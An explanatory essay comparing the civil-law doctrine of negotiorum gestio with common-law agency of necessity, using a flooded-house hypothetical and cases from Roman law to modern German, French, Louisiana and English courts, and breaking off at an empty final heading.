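# Negotiorum gestio and agency of necessity as precedents for unrequested intervention

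## What do the two doctrines govern, and where did they come from?

*Negotiorum gestio* (Latin for "management of affairs") and agency of necessity are private-law doctrines about people who act for someone else without being asked. *Negotiorum gestio* comes from Roman law and survives in countries whose codes descend from it, such as France and Germany, and in mixed legal systems such as Scotland's. Agency of necessity is much narrower and belongs to the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that took their law from England. Lawyers turn to these doctrines when one person has looked after another's property or business without a contract between them, and the two disagree about whether the helper had a right to act, how well she did it, or who bears the cost.

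A woman sees water running out under the front door of the house next to hers. The owner is abroad and does not answer his phone. She breaks a small pane, climbs in, turns off the water and calls a plumber, who repairs the pipe and asks to be paid. Was she allowed to go in? May she now go home and leave the broken window and wet floor as they are, or must she finish what she started? Who has to pay the plumber?

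Lawyers in both traditions start from the rule that people should keep out of one another's affairs. The Austrian civil code treats intervening in someone else's affairs as normally unlawful, and Austrian writers accept the Roman institution but agree on keeping it narrow (Jansen, *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, 2012). In the best-known English statement of the rule, Lord Justice Bowen held in 1886 that a person who spends money to preserve another's property does not, by that alone, acquire any right to repayment: "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs." Lord Sumption quoted him with approval in the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), and noted that many civil-law systems differ on this point. English lawyers call help "officious" when the helper had no good reason to give it unasked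 and the law gives no claim for it.

The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because the owner of the flooded house knows his own circumstances and the money is his. He may have a brother who mends pipes for free, or he may be about to demolish the house.

The owner is the principal (in Latin *dominus negotii*, the master of the affair) and the neighbour is the intervener (*gestor*). If, before leaving, he had asked her to look after the house and she had agreed, there would be a mandate, an agreement by which one person takes on a task for another, and its terms would settle most disputes between them. Authority, by contrast, is the legal power to change the principal's position towards third parties, for example by making a contract that binds him. A man who has agreed to mow the owner's lawn has a mandate but no authority to buy a new mower on the owner's credit.

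The owner can also approve the act after he returns, which is called ratification and treats the act as if he had authorised it from the start. Cases are harder when he never agreed, before or after. Even then, Roman lawyers and their successors hold that the two people can owe each other duties much like those a contract would have created. This relationship is called quasi-contract.

### What each doctrine governs

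The plumber's bill shows how the two doctrines differ. If the neighbour hires the plumber in her own name, the contract is between the two of them, and she has to pay him. Whether she can get the money back from the owner is a matter between intervener and principal, and negotiorum gestio is mainly the law of that relationship. According to Jansen, it has two functions. Part of it returns money and gains to the person entitled to them, as does the law of unjust enrichment, which makes a person give back a benefit that he has no legal ground to keep. The rest resembles a contract for services, in that the intervener has to take care and the owner can claim damages if she manages his affairs badly.

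Now suppose she tells the plumber that she is ordering the repair on the owner's behalf and that he should send the owner the bill. The plumber can hold the owner to that only if she had authority, and the owner gave her none. Agency of necessity, in the strict sense, is the rule that the emergency itself can give her that authority. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* stresses how unusual this is compared with ordinary agency, because it can arise without the principal's knowledge or consent, even if he never led anyone to think he agreed. Once a court finds that the conditions are met, the unauthorised act becomes valid and affects the principal's legal relationships with both the third party and the intervener.

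*Understanding Agency* (2019) gives a more abstract account. It defines an agent as someone who has a power to exercise at least one of the principal's own powers. It finds only three grounds on which the law confers such a power: the principal has shown that he wants it, the principal is an artificial person such as a company and can express a will only through an agent, or someone must protect the principal's interests. Agency of necessity rests on the third ground. This is a strong power in a system that starts from Bowen's rule, because it can make an owner party to a contract he has never heard of.

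English lawyers did not always keep the two questions apart, and also spoke of agency of necessity where a person had spent his own money on preserving someone's goods and wanted it back. The Law Lords objected to that usage in 1982, in *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*. Salvors had stored wheat from a stranded ship in Manila and claimed the cost from the cargo's owners. They won as bailees, because they held goods that belonged to someone else and already owed the owner a duty to look after them. Lord Simon thought agency of necessity should be confined to disputes over whether the intervener had bound the owner to a third party. Lord Sumption took the same view in the UK Supreme Court when he reread an old case about a ship's master who could not land his petroleum at Le Havre and carried it back to London. On his reading, the master had done the cargo's owner a service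 but had not acted as the owner's agent, as he would have if he had, for example, hired a warehouse in the owner's name.

The English neighbour is therefore in a weak position. She held none of the owner's goods and owed him no duty, so on the orthodox view she is what Lord Diplock, in the same 1982 case, called a "mere stranger", who cannot make an owner pay for a benefit he did not want. Sheehan (2008), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, argues that this is misleading and that English law does have a form of negotiorum gestio, though one very different from the German. On his account, the intervener can claim her expenses and any losses she suffered during the intervention. She also has a defence if the owner sues her for an intentional wrong, but not if she was careless. The dispute is partly about how important the exceptions are. Lord Sumption kept Bowen's principle but conceded that over the years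 the exceptions had become more important than the rule.

In England, whether she may go in at all is a separate question, governed by a general principle of necessity that Lord Goff set out in the House of Lords (1989), in a case about medical treatment. If the water is coming through the party wall into her own kitchen, she is protecting her own property, like someone who steps onto a neighbour's land to stop a fire from reaching his own. If only the owner's floorboards are in danger, she is acting to help another person without his consent. Lord Goff's example of such help was a man who commits no wrong when he drags someone out of the path of a vehicle. Lord Goff thought that the principle extends to property and even to some management of a person's affairs. He left aside whether such a helper can recover expenses or pay for the work.

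Civil law also blurs the distinction, because some systems let the intervener represent the principal. This power is a recent part of negotiorum gestio, since Roman law had no true agency, as Sheehan notes in passing, and one person could not make a contract that directly bound another. Jansen dates the power's recognition to the 19th century, and then only in some systems of the French tradition and only where the intervention was justified. It is useful because some legal steps, such as giving notice to end a contract, have no effect unless someone takes them in the absent person's name. It also simplifies claims for payment. If a neighbour arranges a repair without authority to bind the owner, the plumber must claim from the neighbour and the neighbour from the owner, whereas with authority the plumber could claim from the owner directly. The two doctrines still differ in their main purpose,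 but their effects overlap, since a civil-law intervener may in some countries bind the principal and an English one may sometimes recover her costs without having bound him to anything.

### Origins

The Roman rule began with an edict in which the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, announced the claims he would allow. In one clause he promised a legal action where someone had managed another's affairs. The clause seems to have dealt at first with lawsuits. If a man was sued while he was away and a friend defended the case, the two later had to settle what each owed the other. Jurists then extended the clause to other kinds of business. Ulpian, a jurist who wrote a commentary on the edict, thought the clause was necessary because a man with nobody to represent him could lose possession of his property or become liable to a penalty just because he was away.

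According to Jansen, the principal had claims first. He could demand an account, recover whatever the intervener had acquired in running his affairs, and claim damages for mismanagement. The intervener later got a matching claim for expenses and for release from debts she had taken on for him. Her pay and compensation for her own injuries became topics within the institution only from the early modern period, and above all in the 19th century.

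Jansen thinks that fully understanding the Roman institution requires knowing two facts about Rome, one of which is its public morality. Close associates owed each other help, as did patrons and their dependants, called clients. No court would enforce such a duty directly, but acting on it could give rise to claims for damages and expenses. The typical intervener was thus someone from whom the absent man could expect help. He, or far less often she, looked after an estate, took legal action, or repaired a house that was falling down. An emergency might prompt the intervention, but the institution mainly concerned financial interests, and the jurists did not discuss injured rescuers under this heading.

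Roman law also had gaps. Its law of contract was narrow and it had no general action for unjust enrichment, so the jurists also used negotiorum gestio to make people give back what they should not keep. In the *ius commune*, the learned law that European jurists later built on Roman texts, this secondary use became the main one. The Roman morality had gone, and lawyers had come to see the return of unjust gains as a basic demand of justice. Negotiorum gestio became a flexible and rather loosely defined restitution claim, and one influential opinion allowed it even where the principal had protested against the intervention. If restitution is the purpose, it hardly matters whether the intervener meant to help anyone. Many European courts still use it this way. Jansen reports that most of the cases they decide are about recourse, such as when a public authority wants payment for putting out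 a fire, or when someone has performed services under a contract that turns out to be void.

Emergency help became central to negotiorum gestio only from the 18th century. Natural lawyers, who hoped to derive private law from a few rational principles, explained the intervener's claim as a fictitious contract, in which she intended to act for the principal and he presumably would have consented. Consent is easy to presume for steps that avert harm, but not for mere improvements, which nobody has to accept. The theory therefore covers the neighbour who stops the flood, but would not cover her for repainting the owner's front door. By the 19th century, legal writers were treating unselfish help in an emergency as the model case. *Negotiorum Gestio As a Source of Obligation* (Sayın, 2023) still introduces the institution as primarily a matter of helping someone in need, which matches the 19th-century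 view but, if Jansen is right, describes Roman law rather poorly.

Germany has since extended negotiorum gestio to let rescuers claim for their own injuries, which places the risk of the rescue on the person in danger. Jansen finds no trace of that idea in the doctrine before the 20th century, and he calls it a "legal chameleon" as a whole.

The oldest cases on the common-law rule concern the masters of ships in distant ports. A master whose ship or cargo was in trouble might need salvors or a warehouse at once, and the owner was too far away to ask, so judges let him make the contract in the owner's name. *Understanding Agency* considers whether they were making up for the lack of a general negotiorum gestio in English law, but doubts that this lack could justify a power to bind the principal, since other English cases grant reimbursement without one. The doubt seems sound, because a master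 with no cash needs credit on the spot, and a right to sue the owner months later would not help him get it.

The Roman friend and the ship's master both acted for a principal they could not reach. Lord Goff emphasised this in the House of Lords, where he concluded that "the principle is one of necessity, not of emergency". He had a reason to want that conclusion, because the patient in the case would never be able to consent and her situation was not sudden. The Roman history supports him, but the shipping cases do so less clearly because, as he acknowledged, the courts required an emergency before the master could act, though it could be a long one. He also remarked that modern communications have overcome the old difficulty of reaching the owner. In the flooded house, then, the unanswered phone matters as well as the water, because if the owner answered, the neighbour could ask him what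 he wants.

There is also no single civil-law answer to compare with the English one. Jansen reports that German law uses negotiorum gestio very widely and can award the intervener remuneration and damages for personal injury, while French and Scots law do not recognise a claim for remuneration. Scots lawyers apply roughly the classical Roman rules, under which the principal may have claims even when the intervener had no business interfering, whereas the prevailing French opinion long confined negotiorum gestio to justified interventions. Jansen concludes that it would be misleading to speak of a uniform European institution, since there are several, all descended from the Roman one, and lawyers should not confuse them. He raises a similar concern about the model rules first presented in 2006 by the Study Group on a European Civil Code, an academic drafting project. The group took rescue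 as its standard case, and in Jansen's view its rules do not fairly represent the law that European countries actually have.

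## When does civil law allow someone to manage another's affairs unasked?

Civil codes seldom say explicitly that one person may manage another's affairs unasked. They list conditions and legal consequences, from which the reader has to infer what is allowed. For example, if the neighbour who broke a window to get in can recover the plumber's bill from the owner, the law evidently approves of her entry. Because the codes differ, each text has to be examined separately.

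Section 677 of the German Civil Code, under the title *Agency without specific authorisation*, covers anyone who conducts another person's business without instructions or any other entitlement. The manager must act as the other person's interests and wishes require. Section 683 sets the condition for recovering expenses, and section 687 deals with people who treat another's business as their own. Article 419 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (1911) closely resembles section 677. France rewrote its rule in 2016. In the French Ministry of Justice's English translation, article 1301 covers a person who "knowingly and usefully" manages another's affairs without being bound to do so. Louisiana has kept the Roman institution in its codes since 1808 and now defines it in article 2292 of the Louisiana Civil Code, *Management of affairs; definition* (2025).

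The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) is a set of model rules for European private law that von Bar, Clive and colleagues (2009) presented as an academic text in *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*. No parliament or EU institution has approved it, and it is not law anywhere. Its Book V reworks the Study Group's 2006 rules and spells out several points that the older codes leave to judges.

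| Text | Acting for another | No mandate or duty | Fit with the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, §§ 677, 683, 687 | For another; excluded if she thinks the business is her own | No instructions or other entitlement | For expenses: taking it on matches his interest and his real or presumed will |
| French code, art. 1301 | Knowingly | Not bound to act | Useful, and he does not oppose it |
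| Louisiana Civil Code, art. 2292 | To protect another's interests | Without authority | Reasonable belief that he would approve if he knew |
| Swiss Code of Obligations, art. 419 | For another | No mandate | She must run the business to his advantage and as he would presumably intend |
| DCFR, V.–1:101 and 1:103 | Predominant intention to benefit another | No obligation or separate authority to act | Reasonable ground, or his later approval |

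### An affair that belongs to someone else

An "affair" can be almost anything. Article 1301 covers physical as well as legal acts, such as turning off a stopcock or hiring a plumber. The German word *Geschäft*, which the English version renders as "transaction", is just as broad. *Principles of European Law on Benevolent Intervention in Another's Affairs*, the Study Group's commentary on the 2006 rules, includes long-term undertakings and acts that protect someone's person. It excludes acts of a personal nature, presumably including getting married on someone else's behalf.

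A burst pipe in a house is the owner's affair, whatever the neighbour who deals with it intends. Other acts are harder to classify, such as Jansen's example of someone who buys a stamp for a collector unasked. A stamp at an auction could be for anybody, and only the buyer's purpose connects it with the collector. In such cases the claim depends entirely on what the intervener intended.

### Acting for the other person

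A person who does another's business believing it to be his own is not managing the other's affairs, according to a 1919 decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. *Gestion d'affaires. Intention du gérant d'agir pour le compte d'autrui* (Terré and Lequette, 2008) sets out and discusses the case. The playwright Scribe and others had written librettos for Auber's operas and sold the rights to music publishers. Statutes of 1854 and 1866 then lengthened copyright for the benefit of authors' heirs, but the publishers went on selling the works because they thought they owned them. When the heirs sued for the proceeds, a publisher called Benoît answered that he had been managing their affairs and that they owed him for the work. The court rejected this argument because he had sold the works purely for his own business, believing himself their sole owner.

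The same court was more relaxed in 1890, when it let a tenant recover what he had spent on buildings he put up on rented land. He had expected the buildings to be his, but the court held that he had managed his landlord's affair without knowing it. Terré and Lequette explain that French courts did not yet recognise a general claim for unjust enrichment, and that once they did, they no longer needed to pretend that the tenant had been helping anyone. They think the rules treat an intervener rather generously, and that only someone with an unselfish purpose deserves this treatment. The text of 1804, which Criminocorpus reproduces in *Le Code civil* (2023), used only the word "voluntarily". The new article uses "knowingly", which makes the point hard to dispute.

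German law likewise excludes honest mistakes. Under section 687 of the German Civil Code, the rules do not apply to a person who thinks the business is her own. But if the neighbour rents out the owner's driveway on match days and keeps the money, knowing that she has no right to, the owner can choose to claim against her as if she had been managing it for him. If he does, he must give back whatever he has gained from her efforts without a legal ground. She has no claim for expenses of the usual kind because she acted for her own benefit.

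An intervener need not know whom she is helping. If she looks after a house without knowing that the owner sold it last month, section 686 of the German Civil Code makes the new owner the principal. French courts also accept an intervener who does not know who the principal is.

People who step in to help a neighbour usually have their own interests in mind too. Someone who goes next door to stop a leak may also want to keep the water out of her own kitchen. French courts long accepted such mixed motives, for example where one co-owner of a property acted for all of them. Article 1301-4 now provides that a personal interest does not prevent the rules on negotiorum gestio from applying, but the two neighbours then share the cost in proportion to their interests. If the repair costs €600 and a third of what it saved was hers, she bears €200.

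Under the DCFR, her intention to benefit the owner must be "predominant". If she was mainly worried about her kitchen, Book V does not apply, and according to the Study Group's commentary the owner's later approval cannot change that. If her own interest was secondary, Book V still applies, though that interest can reduce her claim. The French solution seems more practical because a court can find out whose walls were at risk and how badly. She probably did not rank her motives as she climbed through the window, and she has good reason to remember them favourably afterwards.

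### No mandate and no duty

These rules do not apply when there is a mandate. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1970) held that negotiorum gestio does not apply when someone provides a service under the owner's directions or by agreement with him.

Book V of the DCFR also excludes an intervener who has a duty to a third party to act. For example, if the neighbour hired the plumber in her own name, he is excluded because his contract with her obliges him to repair the owner's pipe.

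French law also excludes people who only think they are under a duty. Terré and Lequette report that the Cour de cassation held in 1962 that someone who acts because he believes a statute or contract obliges him is not acting spontaneously. Many European courts are less strict and apply negotiorum gestio to services performed under a void contract, where the person who did the work typically believed the contract was valid. French judges do accept an intervener who had a real duty and did more than it required.

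Rescue has been difficult to treat as negotiorum gestio because French criminal law obliges people to help someone in danger, and help required by law is hardly spontaneous. Terré and Lequette give this as one of several reasons why French courts gradually moved away from the doctrine in rescue cases. In 1971 the Cour de cassation refused to apply it to a passer-by who was hurt while helping to catch a thief near a Paris department store. Lower courts resisted, and by 1988 the Cour de cassation seemed to have accepted their view.

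A harder case arises when a statute allows a person to step in but does not order her to. The Louisiana Supreme Court divided over this in *James Self Wilma Self v. Bpx Operating Company* (2024), an oil and gas dispute in which Justice Griffin wrote for the majority. Louisiana can pool neighbouring tracts into one drilling unit with a single operator. If a landowner in the unit has not arranged to sell his share of the oil or gas, a statute lets the operator sell it but requires the operator to pay him his part of the proceeds within 180 days. BPX, the operator, had been deducting the cost of transport, treatment and marketing. The statute did not mention those costs, so BPX argued that it had been managing the landowners' affairs and could recover its expenses as any intervener could.

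The federal trial court agreed with BPX. On appeal, the federal judges found the law unsettled and referred the question to the Louisiana Supreme Court, which rejected BPX's argument. Article 2292 covers someone who acts "without authority", and the operator had authority from the statute. "Authority" here means more than the power to bind a principal to a contract. Before a 1995 revision, the article covered a person acting "of his own accord", and Griffin took the new wording to mean that authority from any source rules out negotiorum gestio. Chief Justice Weimer dissented. He thought "without authority" should mean "without a legal obligation", since an operator who is allowed to sell and chooses to is still acting voluntarily.

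Weimer's reading would bring Louisiana law close to the French text, under which the intervener must not be "bound" to act. Griffin's is closer to the DCFR, which excludes anyone who has separate authority to act without the principal's consent. On the majority's view, negotiorum gestio doesn't cover cases where a legislature has given someone the power to intervene, so its general rule on costs doesn't apply even if the statute doesn't address them.

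### What the principal would want

Most arguments are about whether the intervention suited the principal. Under section 683 of the German Civil Code, taking on the business must correspond to both his interest and his will. An outsider can assess his interest but often not his will. The principal's wishes count if he has made them known; otherwise his presumed will applies, meaning what he would have wanted had he known the facts.

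Presumed will means what this particular owner would want, and what a sensible owner would want is only a rough guide to that. Suppose he has a rotten garden shed that is worthless and slightly dangerous, but was built by his late father. Pulling it down may well be in his interest, but a neighbour who knows about the father should still assume that he would say no. Louisiana's test similarly requires the person who steps in to reasonably believe that the owner himself would approve.

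French law relies on usefulness instead. Article 1301 does not mention the owner's presumed will, but it does require that he not oppose the intervention. The Dutch code, which Jansen quotes, covers a person who knowingly and on a reasonable ground ("op redelijke grond") looks after another's interest. The DCFR also requires a reasonable ground.

None of these texts makes an emergency a condition, though the codes do consider danger for other purposes. Under article 420 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, for example, courts judge an intervener more leniently if she was trying to avert imminent damage. The Study Group's commentary expressly rejects a restriction to emergencies, and also holds that the intervention need not succeed. So a neighbour who picks an absent owner's ripe cherries and sells them for him can be managing his affairs properly, even though there is no emergency.

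This fits badly with the natural lawyers' theory of presumed consent, although the tests of will and usefulness rule out many of the same interventions. An owner would probably agree to someone selling fruit that was about to rot, but probably not to someone installing a new kitchen.

The DCFR adds a condition that the definitions in the older codes lack. An intervener has no reasonable ground for acting if she had a reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes and did not take it. The commentary treats this as a duty to take positive steps, so she cannot simply wait for him to get in touch. She lacks a ground even if he would have agreed, because she made a decision that he could have made himself. She also lacks a ground if she knows or should know that he opposes the intervention.

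How hard she must try to reach the owner depends on how much time she has. If water is running down the stairs, two unanswered calls are probably enough. With the cherries she has perhaps a week, so she should also email the owner and ask the owner's sister. The DCFR does not require an emergency, but an emergency still matters a great deal because it shortens the time in which she could reasonably have asked.

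German law addresses the same concern through a separate duty. Section 681 of the German Civil Code requires the intervener to notify the owner as soon as she can and to wait for his decision if waiting is safe. If she breaches this duty, she may have to pay for the consequences, but she can still claim her expenses under section 683 if the intervention was what he wanted.

### When a careful intervener is wrong

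Suppose the owner has arranged to demolish the house on Monday. He has told nobody in the street, and his phone is off. On Saturday the neighbour sees the water, finds no sign of the planned demolition, and pays a plumber €400 to save the floorboards. She has not been careless, but the repair is useless to the owner, who would have told her not to bother.

If the test is objective, she fails it. Jansen reports that civil lawyers have traditionally used an objective test to decide if an intervention was justified, whether they used the word "usefully", "reasonably" or "well", or required that it match the principal's will and best interest. The test applies to the facts as they stood when she ordered the repair, so a sound repair that gives way a week later still counts as useful. But the demolition was already fixed on Saturday, so the repair was useless from the start, even though she didn't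 know about the plan.

The alternative is to judge the intervention by what a careful person in her position would have believed. She would then recover her €400 unless she was negligent in assessing what the owner needed. Jansen rejects this test. He finds it plausible in tort law (the law of civil wrongs), where the question is whether she deserves blame, but thinks it produces highly implausible results when she claims money. The demolition case supports him. The owner made no mistake and had no chance to stop her, yet he would have to pay for something worthless to him because a stranger's error was understandable.

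There is an argument in her favor, since she was trying to help and only he knew about the demolition. If helpers must bear the loss from every innocent mistake about an absent person's plans, people who see water under a door may do nothing.

Jansen also writes that lawyers have never accepted the careful-intervener test in negotiorum gestio. This seems too strong, at least outside Europe, because Article 2292 of the Louisiana Civil Code has used the manager's "reasonable belief" as its test since 1996, and the neighbour's belief was reasonable. Even there, she might not be repaid, because another article, *Obligations of the owner* (2011), limits repayment to "necessary and useful" expenses, and the owner could argue that repairing a doomed house was neither.

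The DCFR also comes close to a careful-intervener test. Under it, an intervener has no reasonable ground for acting if she should have known that the owner was against the intervention or could reasonably have found out. In the demolition case she could not have known or found out, so she very likely had a reasonable ground. On the same facts, her claim would fail under section 683 of the German code, read literally, because that section requires the intervention to correspond to the owner's interest and will, regardless of what she believed.

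### Must the intervention be justified before the owner can claim?

The conditions discussed so far determine what the intervener can claim. A larger dispute is whether the owner's claims against her should also depend on her intervention being justified.

Jansen describes the traditional law of negotiorum gestio in most European systems as deliberately lopsided. Once a manager has intentionally taken on an owner's affairs, the owner has claims against the manager, whatever the manager's reasons were. Those reasons matter only if the manager claims against the owner.

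During the 20th century many German and French writers preferred a symmetrical scheme, called *berechtigte Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag* in German, or justified management without a mandate. A justified intervention gives both sides claims against each other. It also gives the intervener a defence if the owner sues in tort, for example over a window broken during the intervention. An unjustified intervention does not count as negotiorum gestio. Jansen concedes that the scheme is simple and perhaps intuitively plausible. It resembles an ordinary contract, in which the two sides' rights arise together, and it clearly separates lawful helpers from wrongdoers.

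His objection is that it withdraws the owner's protection when the intervener had no good reason to act, which is when the owner needs it most. Suppose the neighbour has the owner's number but does not ring, and lets his empty house to tourists in August for €2,000, sure that he will be pleased with the money. He is horrified. Under the German code she was still conducting his business for him, so she owes him an account and the rent. Under the DCFR she had no reasonable ground to act, because she could have asked him. Book V therefore does not apply, and neither do its duties to report, to account and to hand over what she obtained.

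The owner can also bring the intervention under Book V of the DCFR by approving of what the intervener did. He would then have to accept all of its rules, including her right to reasonable expenses, for an intervention he never wanted.

In its series *Principles of European Law*, the Study Group on a European Civil Code treats negotiorum gestio as part of the law between contract and tort, filling gaps that those two leave, and bases the rules on whether the intervener had a reasonable ground for acting. According to the commentary, the aims include encouraging neighbourly solidarity and balancing the intervener's interests against the principal's protection from officious meddling. Special rules for deserving helpers serve those aims well enough, and officious interveners can be left to the general law, which the DCFR sets out in Book VI, on damage, and Book VII, on unjustified enrichment.

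That answers part of Jansen's objection. The horrified owner can sue for damage to his house, and he may well get the rent through Book VII. But he loses the right to a report and an account, which matters because he was abroad and does not know how many tourists there were or what they paid. Jansen seems to be right on this point, and the drafters could have met it by keeping the duties to report and account for any intentional intervener.

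His further claim that the symmetrical scheme has not been accepted anywhere is weaker, because he himself reports that the prevailing French opinion long confined negotiorum gestio to justified interventions. In 2012 he expected the French reform to cover unjustified ones again. The 2016 text seems to exclude them, since article 1301 imposes an agent's duties on a person who manages another's affairs "usefully", which a useless intervener does not do. The owner can still sue such an intervener under the general rule in article 1240 for any harm she causes by her fault.

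Jansen goes further and asks whether one set of conditions should govern so many different claims. The conditions for repaying a plumber's bill may differ from those for paying the helper a wage or compensating her for a broken leg. He suggests first analysing each claim under contract, enrichment or tort, and then deciding whether negotiorum gestio still has a place. No code has adopted this approach, but the flooded house shows its appeal, because a small change in the facts can affect one aspect of the neighbour's position without changing the others.

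### The flooded house in Germany, France and Louisiana

On the original facts, the neighbour meets the requirements of section 683 in Germany, article 1301 in France and article 2292 in Louisiana. She knows the house is someone else's, nobody asked or obliged her to act, and stopping the water is useful and what almost any owner would want. She would also satisfy the DCFR, since the owner did not answer when she rang.

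If he answers and tells her to go in and call a plumber, she has his instructions, and their agreement governs in all three places. If he tells her to keep out, she no longer meets the French definition and will have great difficulty meeting the other two, apart from some exceptions for duties in which the public has an interest. The case is harder if he says, "I'm boarding, I'll call you back," and hangs up, because he knows about the water but has neither agreed nor refused. Article 1301 still covers her, because an owner who knows of the intervention and does not oppose it remains a principal. In Germany she can still rely on his presumed will. In Louisiana, *Duties of the manager; notice to the owner* (2011) normally requires the manager to wait for directions, but not while there is immediate danger, as there is here while the water is still running.

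The codes differ more clearly if she has his number but does not call. Suppose he was at a hotel with his phone beside him and would have agreed at once. In Germany she keeps her claim for expenses because the intervention matched his real interest and presumed will, although she should have notified him. In France she also qualifies, because the intervention was useful and he did not oppose it. The result in Louisiana is less certain, because the definition does not require a call, but a court might doubt that her belief was reasonable when one call would have settled the matter. Under the DCFR she has no reasonable ground for acting unless she can show that the seconds needed to call him mattered. Without that ground, she depends on his later approval.

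Finally, suppose that he never answers, and that after the pipe is mended she also repaints the hall, where the water has left a brown stain. The law treats the repair as before but judges the repainting separately. In Germany the repainting is probably not justified, because she has no basis for presuming what colour he would want. Without his ratification, section 684 leaves her only a claim in unjust enrichment. A French court could more easily accept the repainting, since a freshly painted wall is arguably useful and he has not opposed it. If the court disagrees, article 1301-5 also leads to unjust enrichment. In Louisiana she must have been protecting his interests, which is hard to show if she only covered a stain, though it would be easy if the plaster was damp. Her position is stronger if he had told her in the spring that he meant to paint the hall white and she painted it white.

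The DCFR gives the plainest answer, and for the same reason as before. Paint can wait until he picks up the phone.

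## When does the common law treat an emergency as authority to act?

An English court would also ask whether the neighbour could have phoned the owner, but to decide the narrower question of whether the emergency gave the neighbour authority to order the repair in the owner's name. If it did, the plumber can claim payment directly from the owner. English judges rarely accept that an emergency gave such authority.

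Lord Justice Slade listed the conditions in the Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), a case that lawyers call *The Choko Star* after the ship in it. The master of a ship in trouble can bind the owners of her cargo to a contract with salvors, who rescue ships and cargo for a reward, if:

1. the ship needs the salvors' help;
2. he cannot practicably reach the cargo's owners or get their instructions;
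3. he acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo; and
4. it is reasonable to make that particular contract.

Both sides in the case accepted this list. It omits the condition that the agent already has the property in his care, because a ship's master always meets it. An Australian textbook, Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency*, puts that condition first, requiring that someone has entrusted the agent with another's property. According to *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, courts usually look for an existing relationship but have sometimes done without one. The neighbour has no such relationship, so her authority is doubtful regardless of the water.

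Lawyers also disagree about how hard it must be to reach the principal. Under Slade's test, contact must not be reasonably practicable. Under Thomson Reuters' version, it must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption described the case law as requiring that communication be impossible and that the agent act for the "sole benefit" of the cargo. Read literally, "sole benefit" would exclude most salvage contracts, because refloating a ship also helps the shipowner. Slade's wording fits the salvage cases better.

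### Attempts to extend the rule beyond ships

The early shipping cases were often about borrowing. In *The Gratitudine* (1801), a ship carrying fruit from Trieste to London put into Lisbon badly damaged, and her master had no money for repairs. He borrowed it on a bottomry bond, a loan the borrower repays only if the ship arrives safely, and pledged the cargo as well as the ship. Sir William Scott, the Admiralty judge, upheld the pledge. He held that a master ordinarily has only to keep the cargo safe and carry it, but that a sudden necessity can force the role of agent on him.

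This was a considerable power, because a man whom a London merchant had never appointed could pledge the merchant's fruit to pay for repairs to someone else's ship. But if the ship had stayed in Lisbon, the fruit would probably have rotted.

In *Hawtayne v Bourne* (1841) a bank tried to apply the same reasoning on land. The manager of a mine had fallen behind with the miners' wages, and the miners had obtained warrants to seize the mine's equipment. He borrowed from the bank to pay them, and the bank sued one of the mine's owners for the money. The bank lost, even though the emergency was real and the manager, unlike a stranger, already worked for the owners. Baron Parke refused to hold that an emergency lets an agent borrow on his principal's credit. He knew of only two exceptions. One was the ship's master, whose power he thought came from the special nature of a master's job. The other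 was a person who honours someone else's bill of exchange (a written order to pay money) to save that person's credit.

Mr Justice McCardie was much keener to extend the rule. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924) he said that "an expanding society demands an expanding common law", and he thought that agency of necessity could apply beyond ships. The case was a poor one for extending the rule. A Romanian merchant had bought furs from dealers in London during the First World War and paid most of the price. When German forces occupied Romania, the dealers could neither send him the furs nor write to him. They later sold the furs to other people and argued that they had done so as his agents of necessity.

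McCardie rejected the argument. Properly stored furs keep, and these were rising in value, so the dealers had no need to sell them. He also found that the dealers had not acted in good faith in the buyer's interest. *Prager* is an odd authority because the judge widened the doctrine in principle but applied it so strictly that the agents lost.

In two cases from the 1940s, people sold goods they had stored as a favour. In *Sachs v Miklos* (1948), a man left his furniture in someone's house and lost touch. The householder later wanted the space, got no reply to letters, and sold the furniture. In *Munro v Willmott* (1949), a car owner left the car in an inn's yard. After several years the innkeeper wanted to use the yard, could not find the owner, and repaired and sold the car.

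Both sellers were liable for conversion, the civil wrong of dealing with another person's goods as if they were one's own. They already had the goods in their care and had tried to contact the owner. But neither the furniture nor the parked car needed to be sold urgently, and the sellers' wish to have their space back did not create an emergency for the owner. The innkeeper did get credit for the repairs.

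Lord Justice Scrutton answered McCardie in *Jebara v Ottoman Bank* (1927). He thought it less difficult to extend the doctrine where something unforeseen happens while an existing agent is doing their job. He considered the position quite different where there was no earlier agency, such as when someone finds perishable goods or an animal. The neighbour is in much the same position as the finder. Her presence when the pipe bursts is not in itself a reason to make the owner a party to her contracts.

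### Acting in the principal's interest

A ship's master can face a real emergency, be unable to ask anyone for instructions, and still fail to establish agency of necessity because he was not acting for the cargo in particular. *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a High Court of Australia case, concerned the steamship *Mangola*, which left Sydney in December 1941 with flour for Singapore. Naval orders diverted the ship to Batavia, now Jakarta. Singapore fell while the ship waited in Batavia for permission to unload, which never came. The master decided to abandon the voyage. The navy told him to join a convoy for Fremantle, but he found no convoy at the meeting point and sailed to Australia alone.

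The shipowner then made the flour's owner pay £795 for the journey back, claiming that the master had acted as the flour owner's agent of necessity. The master had trouble asking for instructions because he was not allowed to use the ship's radio and a naval officer had wrongly told him that he could not send private messages from the port.

Four of the five judges still held that the flour's owner could have the money back. The master had sailed home to save the ship and everything in her as a single venture, not to preserve the flour in particular. The trial judge had thought the master was only obeying naval orders. The result seems hard on the shipowner, since the flour came home safely. But the *Mangola* would have had to leave Batavia even with an empty hold, so it is difficult to see the voyage as a service to the flour's owner.

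Courts are less strict about salvage contracts, where nobody objects that the salvors are also saving the ship. The reason may be that salvors expect a contribution from everyone whose property they save, whereas this shipowner was charging a customer for a voyage it needed to make anyway.

### When there is time to ask the owner

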